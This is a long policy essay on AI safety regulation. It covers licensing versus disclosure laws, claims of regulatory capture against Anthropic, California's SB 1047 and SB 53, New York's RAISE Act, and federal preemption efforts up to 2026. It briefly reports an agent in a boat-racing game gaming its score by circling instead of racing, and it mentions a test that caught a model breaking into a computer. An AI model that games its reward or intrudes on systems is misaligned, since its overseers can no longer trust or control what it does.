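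She doesn't test a particular law against all five features, but simplified versions of two laws show how much the details matter. Suppose a licensing law requires developers to get permission from an agency, which may refuse, before they train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A publication law would instead require the same developers to publish a safety plan that names the dangers they test for and the results that would make them hold a model back. Nobody would have to approve the plan, but the state could fine a company that breaks it or lies about it.

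The licensing law stops developers from acting on what they know until officials agree with them. The publication law lets developers act without waiting, and customers, insurers and other engineers can act on what the developers publish. It does less for everyone else, because reading a company's plan doesn't let them opt out of a catastrophe.

Both laws set their thresholds in a simple unit, computing power, and both let people combine finished models however they like. But a threshold written into a statute goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power. An outdated threshold might mean some weeks of paperwork for a small company under the publication law, while under the licensing law it could end the company's whole project.

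The licensing law is better at holding companies to commitments. A company that would like to slow down may fear that its rivals won't, and an agency that can refuse them all a license removes much of that fear, at least within one country. A published plan is a weaker commitment, and it won't last if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient, so a law that relies on published plans would at least have to require notice and reasons for each change.

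The publication law is clearly better for criticism and competition. Outsiders can compare the plans, and rivals can copy the best ideas. A licensing agency might have to keep much of its evidence secret, and a newcomer with an unfamiliar method would have to persuade officials used to established ones. Outsiders can't see whether a company follows its published plan, however, so the publication law would work best alongside audits and whistleblower protection.

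The publication law also lets each company write its own detailed rules within a general duty, as Postrel recommends, although companies might compete to write the least demanding rules. A licensing agency could allow some of this variety by accepting certificates from several private auditors, but it would still make the final decision.

So licensing fails most of Postrel's test, while a duty to publish passes most of it. But her test is about openness, and a company under that duty could publish an honest plan that accepted a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, follow it exactly and break no law. Trial and error works only if people survive their errors, so the case for a power to refuse permission is strongest for the few systems that might kill vast numbers of people, and very weak for ordinary models.

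A power to refuse could also be much narrower than a general licence. An agency might be allowed to stop a training run only when published tests had revealed a specific danger, with a quick appeal to a judge, and the power could lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it. Amodei's proposal to let the state block training when capabilities outgrow safeguards could take this form. Legislators might still renew the power out of habit, and officials might stretch the meaning of "specific". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent could accept those risks and still fear tyranny as much as someone who thinks catastrophe practically impossible and so has no reason to accept them.

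## The claim that the warnings serve those who give them

Amodei runs a company that trains AI models, and he wants the state to have the power to stop companies from training dangerous ones. Critics suspect that he would profit from the rules he asks for. Economists explained how companies can profit from regulation of their own industry long before anyone proposed to regulate AI.

### Stigler and Yandle on who wants regulation

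In 1971 George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, proposed that economists treat regulation as a product that politicians supply to companies in exchange for campaign money and jobs. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list what an industry can get this way: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for its products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought companies usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. Voters rarely object, because a rule takes too little from each of them to make studying it worthwhile.

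Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways carried freight over shorter distances, and so competed with trucks more directly. But states with long railway hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. He also claimed that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation and benefit from it. In the sentence before that one, which Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reproduces, he allows that the state may instead thrust regulation on an industry. Carrigan and Coglianese consider "as a rule" an exaggeration, because companies often fight rules and lose. They add that a rule can serve both an industry and the public.

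In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but he met businesspeople who were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* illustrated the reason with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut the legal competition for a day. (Andreessen moved the story to Prohibition.) Yandle's theory was meant to explain why bad rules are hard to repeal, not to show whether a rule is bad, and in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* he called it "crude".

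The bootlegger gains from the law because it closes the bars but leaves him in business. To show that an AI company is a bootlegger, a critic has to show that the rule the company supports would hurt its competitors more than it would hurt the company.

### Andreessen's bootleggers

Andreessen casts the chief executives of AI companies as the bootleggers in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks then grew larger.

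The big banks lobbied hard against much of the law, so their growth doesn't prove that they wanted it. But in 2015 Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, told investors that tougher regulation had raised the barriers to entry in his business. A company can oppose a rule and still end up benefiting from the protection it provides. Lobbying records are useful evidence of what companies expect from a law, but they can't show what it will do.

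In a16z's copy of the essay, Andreessen says it isn't enough to identify the people behind a movement and impugn their motives. A few paragraphs later he does impugn their motives, on the ground that their position is unscientific and extreme. He suspects that people who build AI and warn about it are boasting about how important their work is. He says safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". He thinks AI risk has become a cult, like earlier movements that expected the end of the world.

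### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 the charge came from the White House. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, had given a speech at a conference in Berkeley, which he published on 13 October. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes. With AI, he says, we have turned on the light and found a real creature. He calls himself both an optimist about the technology and "deeply afraid" of it.

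Clark gives some reasons. In 2016 he and Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent learning to play a boat-racing game. The agent stopped racing and drove in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that earned more points. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, since their makers can't specify exactly what they want. He also says that models have begun to write parts of the software used to train their successors. He wants the public to force companies to share data on employment and on users' mental health, and to publish details when their systems misbehave, but he doesn't ask for licences.

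Sacks answered the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025) and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called this "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*) and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week after Sacks's accusation, Amodei published a statement on Anthropic's work with the government (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

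One passage in Clark's speech does help Sacks. He tells his audience that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis will surely come, and that they should have policies ready for it. This strategy relies on alarm, but most campaigners have a similar one, and it doesn't show that Clark's fear is false or that he wants to exclude competitors. Clark also questions motives, saying that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool.

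In his statement, Amodei answered the claim about start-ups by saying that tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is true of start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic might well gain if a start-up that trains a competing model failed. Amodei's better answer was that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts any company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

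### Who has to comply

SB 53 makes developers of the largest models disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). With rented chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice and cost $2 an hour, roughly as Nvidia's H100 did in 2025, reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Newer chips will lower the cost, but for now few small companies reach the threshold.

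The main duties apply only to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Amodei's word "exempt" is slightly too strong for the others, because a smaller frontier developer must still publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

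Sacks has argued that the makers of many small custom models could not afford the fixed cost of such rules. SB 53 would rarely impose that cost on them, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads a large model and adapts it for dentists therefore seems to fall outside the law.

Fixed costs do weigh more on the smaller of two covered companies. If compliance took ten people at $300,000 each, it would cost 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million, and about 0.04 per cent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote. The smaller company would spend fourteen times as large a share of its revenue, but 0.6 per cent is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

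Most of the industry's lobbying doesn't fit the cartel story either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill. Two trade groups opposed it outright, and three more opposed it unless the legislature amended it, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong. To meet objections, legislators had already raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024.

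Anthropic probably did gain something from SB 53. The legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic had been doing this since 2023, so the law required little change from it and forced competitors that had done less to catch up. But the competitors with the most catching up to do were other large companies, not the start-ups that Sacks was defending.

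The suspicion has more force against the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. The European threshold takes no account of revenue, and at the same prices 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, the largest American laboratory, had lobbied European officials to weaken the law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. He may never have meant his first request, or he may have learned what a licence would involve, but either way he was hardly still seeking protection through licensing.

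Anthropic's interest is plainer in its proposals about foreign competitors. In July 2026 Amodei called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to authoritarian countries, and for a crackdown on "distillation", which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. According to Quartz (2026), he denied ever aiming to protect AI companies from competition. Yet Anthropic had just accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models on a huge scale, and a ban on distillation would protect Anthropic from cheaper copies of its own product. Rules against substitutes are on Stigler's list. There may still be good reasons for these rules, and Anthropic has given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. But legislators should want evidence from someone other than Anthropic.

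### Effective altruism's money

Critics also suspect the researchers and campaigners who don't sell AI. Much of their money comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Stephen McAleese tallied its grants for the forum LessWrong and estimated in 2023 that it had spent about $336 million on AI safety, about 12 per cent of its total giving. In October 2023, Politico reported that the foundation was also paying, through a fellowship programme, for staff who worked on AI policy in Congress.

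The movement's ties to Anthropic are close. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Amodei and was engaged to his sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with colleagues from OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for research on existential risk, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025.

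Readers of a report on AI risk deserve to know these things. A donor who funds research into the dangers of AI and also owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, even if he gives the profits away. The money also influences which questions people study, since a young researcher can more easily get a grant to study how AI might escape control than to argue that it won't. But the foundation has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament weakened the case for alarm by finding that superforecasters were far less worried than specialists.

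Andreessen's remark about salaries does not explain some of the best-known warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. People who wanted only money could have made more by staying and saying nothing.

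The word "cult" implies that members think alike and that doubt is dangerous. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some AI safety research, surveyed more than 200 effective altruists and found them lukewarm about longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The respondents were volunteers and may not represent the movement, but their answers don't fit the image of a cult fixated on the apocalypse. The movement's forum also published the post by a former believer who lost faith in its arguments about AI. The movement trusted Bankman-Fried far too much, as did the venture capitalists who invested in his exchange.

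The label "doomer" is also inaccurate, because many of the people who are most afraid of AI expect it to work better than their critics expect. Clark says the real pessimists about technology are people who think human-level AI is impossible.

### The same suspicion from the left

Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres also see an ideology behind the warnings, but they think Andreessen's side shares it. In a 2024 article in First Monday, they grouped seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and its ambition to improve the human stock. In their view, people who promise that AI will bring utopia and people who fear that it will kill everyone both believe in a godlike machine, and both draw money and attention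 towards building it. Meanwhile, existing AI systems discriminate against people and depend on exploited workers to label their data.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on where longtermism came from. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a defined purpose, and nobody can do that for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres want companies to build AI for specific tasks and show that it is safe for those tasks. Their proposal would restrict the industry far more than SB 53 does. An advocate who fears extinction could accept much of it.

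The history is less useful for judging how dangerous AI is. Some early transhumanists were eugenicists, and a few people in these movements have said ugly things about race and intelligence. But Hinton's fear of losing control of AI doesn't depend on any belief about heredity, and neither does a test that catches a model breaking into a computer.

AlgorithmWatch complains more narrowly that speculation about superintelligence distracts governments from holding companies accountable for present systems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in all. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but it didn't make them less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. The experiments can't show whether the same is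 true of legislators with limited time or foundations with limited money.

### What a motive can prove

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, and an expert with nothing to gain warns her about it. If he would give the warning 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to about 31 per cent. If the warning comes instead from an executive who would give it in either case because it helps his company, she should stay at 10 per cent. His motive can make his warning worthless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 10 per cent.

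A person's self-interest in giving a warning doesn't affect evidence that others can check without trusting that person. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face doesn't become false because Anthropic finds it convenient, and the text of SB 53 is the same whatever its supporters' motives.

The same reasoning applies to people who profit when there are no rules. On the day Andreessen's essay appeared in June 2023, Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* that AI is central to many of the start-ups Andreessen invests in. His firm, a16z, accuses large companies of blocking newer competitors in *The Little Tech Agenda*, and in a later essay it cites the theory of bootleggers and Baptists as the reason it built its own political operation. Sacks is also an investor. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still held stakes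 in 449 companies with ties to AI while advising the president. He rejected the article's suggestion that he was profiting from his office. Investors don't all want the same thing, though. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic against Sacks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

People are more believable when they say things that don't suit them. Toner belongs to the AI safety community and criticizes it as too fond of central control. Andreessen invests in AI and writes that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. Both statements deserve more weight than his assurance that AI won't kill anyone because it isn't alive, or Anthropic's assurance that a ban on copying its models is good for everybody else.

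## How the charge was used against safety laws, 2024 to mid-2026

Opponents of a 2024 California bill made all four claims. They said it rested on speculation, required impossible proof, created an agency with too much power and favoured the largest companies.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 that February. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut the model down. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the aim was to prevent disasters such as mass casualties from a weapon, or more than $500 million of damage from a cyberattack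 on infrastructure. The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. By July, Fortune (2024) reported, the argument had become so bitter that Wiener compared it to the gang war in West Side Story.

The most alarming accusation came from start-ups, in a letter organised by the early-stage investor Y Combinator. The letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). At that stage the bill did require companies to certify facts about their models under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means stating something you know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have counted. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim a scare tactic.

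A month later Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury and made a narrower argument. Executives would have to swear to matters as vague as the size of a possible catastrophe, so their lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, and the state would learn very little from the list. That is a good argument against the certificate, but it doesn't support the claim that people would be jailed for failing to predict the future.

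Wiener said the bill did not apply to start-ups and Andreessen Horowitz said it did, partly because they disagreed about what a start-up is. The firm pointed out that several young companies it had funded had received well over $100 million to pay for training. Some of them might have trained a covered model one day, although the threshold applied to the cost of a single model, not the total a company had raised. Most people who hear that a law will hurt start-ups don't think of companies that can spend $100 million on one model.

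Andreessen Horowitz also misapplied one of the bill's thresholds. It warned that at least three existing models already exceeded the lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further. Those models, which included GPT-4, had used that much computing power in their original training, where a higher threshold applied. By Wiener's account, no public model had reached the higher threshold. The firm also compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which would have covered a modern phone. That comparison fails because those controls counted only computing power, whereas SB 1047 also set a training-cost threshold of $100 million, adjusted for inflation.

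The accusation closest to safetyism was that SB-1047 required proof of safety. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, opponents wrote that the bill put the precautionary principle into law and would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Researchers at Caltech called such confidence "virtually impossible", and they were right. But the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean full or practical certainty. That standard was much weaker than the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein rejects.

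Other complaints had more merit. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener replied that he had already limited the duty to models in the developer's possession. Brookings found the text ambiguous, since one clause still applied the duty to any covered model without qualification. Andreessen Horowitz also had reason to worry about the proposed Frontier Model Division, an agency that, from 2027, could have changed the definition of a covered model with few limits.

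Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, doubted the danger itself. In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, she wrote that SB 1047 was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation. Wiener replied in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that opponents kept dismissing his supporters as "doomers" although the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on banks and power grids. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, most of them on the subjects she had named. Lofgren was right that there was little evidence that AI models could help to cause mass casualties, but the bill would have made developers run tests that might show whether their models could.

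In August legislators gave way on most of this. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries, and removed the penalty of perjury. They limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled, and replaced the Frontier Model Division with a smaller board. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, Anthropic was behind many of the final amendments. The largest change, made at its request, allowed the state's attorney general to sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, which Brookings considered a significant loss of protection.

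Opponents were not satisfied. The newsletter From the New World, which called the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence", said that the agency had disappeared in name only. Dean Ball, a more careful critic, still thought the bill sweeping. He complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that people had argued about liability but hardly discussed the rest of the bill, such as the new auditing industry and the identity checks on data centres' customers.

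### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large systems even when they did something basic, regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

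Little of this resembles the charge of safetyism. A critic who thinks advocates exaggerate the danger would hardly complain that their bill doesn't cover dangerous models. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve." He called the bill well-intentioned and accused nobody of seeking power or profit. He was closest to the critics when he asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and worried about curtailing innovation.

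Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill covering more models, and recalled that a few weeks earlier Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reasons were lobbying, fear for the industry or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Wiener said in a statement from the California State Senate that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

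Newsom's later conduct supports the doubters on one point. In 2025 he signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest developers, so he can't have thought that limit was enough reason to reject a bill. But SB 53 was a much lighter law, and it followed the advice of experts he had recruited when he vetoed SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li. So his request for more evidence may well have been sincere.

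His preference for regulating uses also has problems. Mowshowitz points out that people can use a sufficiently capable general model for almost anything, and that once they can download it, nobody can enforce limits on its use. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but also feared this alternative, because separate rules for every use could burden far more businesses than a law aimed at a few laboratories.

### Vance in Paris

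Vice President JD Vance came much closer to the charge of safetyism in February 2025, at a summit of governments and technology companies in Paris. In Vance (2025), *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he says he has come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He says such conferences are usually "too risk averse" and that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He promises a plan for AI that avoids "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also tells the other leaders to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since the rules may be for its own benefit.

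The speech warned European governments but imposed no requirements. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described it as part of a widening three-way rift over AI. Richards (2025), a policy director at the Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for choosing permissionless innovation over the precautionary principle and called the Biden administration's approach "fundamentally fear-based".

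Vance's suspicion of dominant companies was generally reasonable, but it did not fit SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the previous summer. He also said that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing" it, without distinguishing a ban from a duty to test. But near the end of his speech he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", and he compared AI to a sabre of Lafayette's that he had held the day before, a weapon that is dangerous in the wrong hands.

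### Two institutes change their names

Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. The institute gave the advocates' fears no less attention after the change, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research into keeping AI systems under human control.

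In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. Yet he kept the centre's voluntary agreements with AI companies and told it to test models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry. He also gave it the new job of resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

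Both governments therefore dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the testing that advocates cared about. The word had come to cover both preventing biological attacks and policing what a chatbot may say, and officials who disliked the policing could disown it without giving up the work of preventing attacks.

### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote. The moratorium's supporters talked mainly about China and the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had told a committee that America "cannot allow regulation, even the supposedly benign kind, to choke innovation" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*).

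The worry about conflicting rules had some basis, since state legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills that year. Most of those bills failed, however, and few dealt with catastrophe. The moratorium also set no federal standard to replace the laws it would suspend.

Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, and seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Cruz tried to persuade states by tying it to federal money for broadband, and then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. Blackburn wanted to protect children online, and also musicians, whom a Tennessee law shields from AI imitations of their voices. She decided the compromise protected neither group well enough, abandoned it and moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina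 against.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium was bound to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The senators also did not endorse the advocates' view of AI by voting this way. A senator could vote to remove the moratorium to protect country singers or the rights of states while thinking that fear of superintelligence was nonsense.

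### The order of December 2025 and the framework of March 2026

Republicans tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states concerned, and promised Congress a proposal for preempting state laws. A president can't override a state law by order, so the effect depended on judges, Congress and how much the states needed the money.

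The order's main reasons were that a patchwork of state rules was costly, especially for start-ups, and that some states were forcing political bias on AI. It cited as an example a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. According to Smith, David Sacks called such laws "ideological meddling" that month. This complaint is about equality rules and has little to do with fear of catastrophe. The order also said that the coming proposal should leave state laws on child safety alone.

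The administration published that proposal, its National Policy Framework for AI, in March 2026. It recommends that Congress legislate on child protection, the effects of AI infrastructure on communities, copyright, free speech, innovation, worker training, and preemption. Smith, who is hostile to it, calls it an industry growth strategy with limited safeguards. She complains that it omits bias, transparency, the environment, and most of data privacy. Catastrophic risk is not among the framework's seven priorities or the omissions she lists.

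Smith says the framework reflects an ideology that treats AI progress as inevitable, and quotes Sacks, one of the framework's main architects, comparing attempts to stop technology to "ordering the tides to stop". The argument that AI progress is inevitable differs from the charge of safetyism, because if nobody can slow AI down, trying to is futile whether the people trying are hysterical or sensible. It also proves little about the laws the administration wanted to preempt, since most of them were not meant to stop AI.

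### The laws that passed

A year to the day after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It covers catastrophes that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of dangers. Legislators left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty and duty of reasonable care. The fines are also far lower than under the earlier bill, where a first fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power.

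New York's RAISE Act became milder in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it stupid and said it would hurt America while its adversaries raced ahead. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that it might endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that they had written it to exclude such companies.

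Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, just over a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. The revised act drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cuts the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is stricter than the Californian law in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and answer to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

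### "Safetyism" and its relatives

Neither Newsom's message nor Vance's speech contains the word "safetyism". Opponents in these fights more often used other terms, which make different accusations. "Doomer" implies that people believe something false about the danger, as does "Doomsday-Driven" in Reason's headline *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. "Fear-mongering", which Sacks accused Anthropic of, implies that they spread fear for gain, whatever they believe. "Hand-wringing" implies that they worry when they ought to be building. "Safetyism" is the only one of these terms that means they refuse to trade safety for anything else. The nearest equivalent in the debate on SB 1047 was the coalition's complaint about the precautionary principle.

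Supporters of regulation used some of this language too. Wiener accused investors who opposed a safety law of creating fear among developers, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to his portrayal of the investors as "fearmongers".

### How much the framing changed

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, argues that stories about AI narrow the policies that governments consider. It compares Andreessen's manifesto with a text from Yudkowsky's institute and one from a group that studies AI's present harms. It finds that the manifesto presents caution as irrational or ideological, which would leave little reason to bargain over the details of a law. But the paper covers only these three texts and does not trace any of them into a statute. To show that the framing mattered, one would want evidence that lawmakers changed a bill in response to it or gave it as their reason.

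The amendments to SB 1047 come closest to meeting that standard. Brookings thinks the false claim about certainty probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance", and legislators dropped the perjury clause after the warnings about jail. But the amendment that weakened the bill most came from Anthropic, which takes catastrophic risk seriously. The veto is even harder to explain. Newsom governed a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, by his own count, and senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had come out against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued on its campaign website that the bill would let China take the lead. Any of these could have been enough to prompt the veto, and Newsom's veto message uses almost none of the critics' language.

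Vance did adopt the framing, but his speech came after the main decision and explained a policy that already existed. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. France had also left "safety" out of the summit's title before Trump won the election. The framing probably influenced the American institute's name, since Lutnick's reasons resemble Vance's, but it did not end the testing. Britain's motives are less clear. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, but one of its stated objections was that the text contained too little about national security.

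In the fight over the moratorium, the critics' framing either failed or was irrelevant. The senators who defeated the moratorium cared more about federalism, children and musicians. Trump's December 2025 order relied on arguments about compliance costs and political bias, which he could have made even if nobody had ever warned of extinction.

The charge did not stop California and New York from passing SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It may still have influenced what the laws contain, because their sponsors had watched SB 1047 fail and knew which parts had been criticized. But the parts that were dropped were also the ones that would have cost companies most, through audits, large fines or a blocked release, and companies would have lobbied against those even if they had agreed with the advocates about the danger.

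## The campaign of September 2026 and the voters' answer

In September 2026 the American government itself began making the charge against AI safety. Two people from Anthropic had provoked it within a week, one by resigning and the other, the chief executive, by asking the industry to slow down.

### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was marketing and said that, if anything, executives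 play down in the press what they admit in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He added, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence do so. He considers the risk from current models low, and Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

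Coxon's account is good evidence that people in the laboratories are afraid, but weak evidence that their fear is justified. It also counts against the theory that companies invent the danger to advertise their products, because he had no stake in Anthropic's value. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at the company for only four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He told Axios that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, which weakened his story. He was bolder with the Wall Street Journal, saying that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

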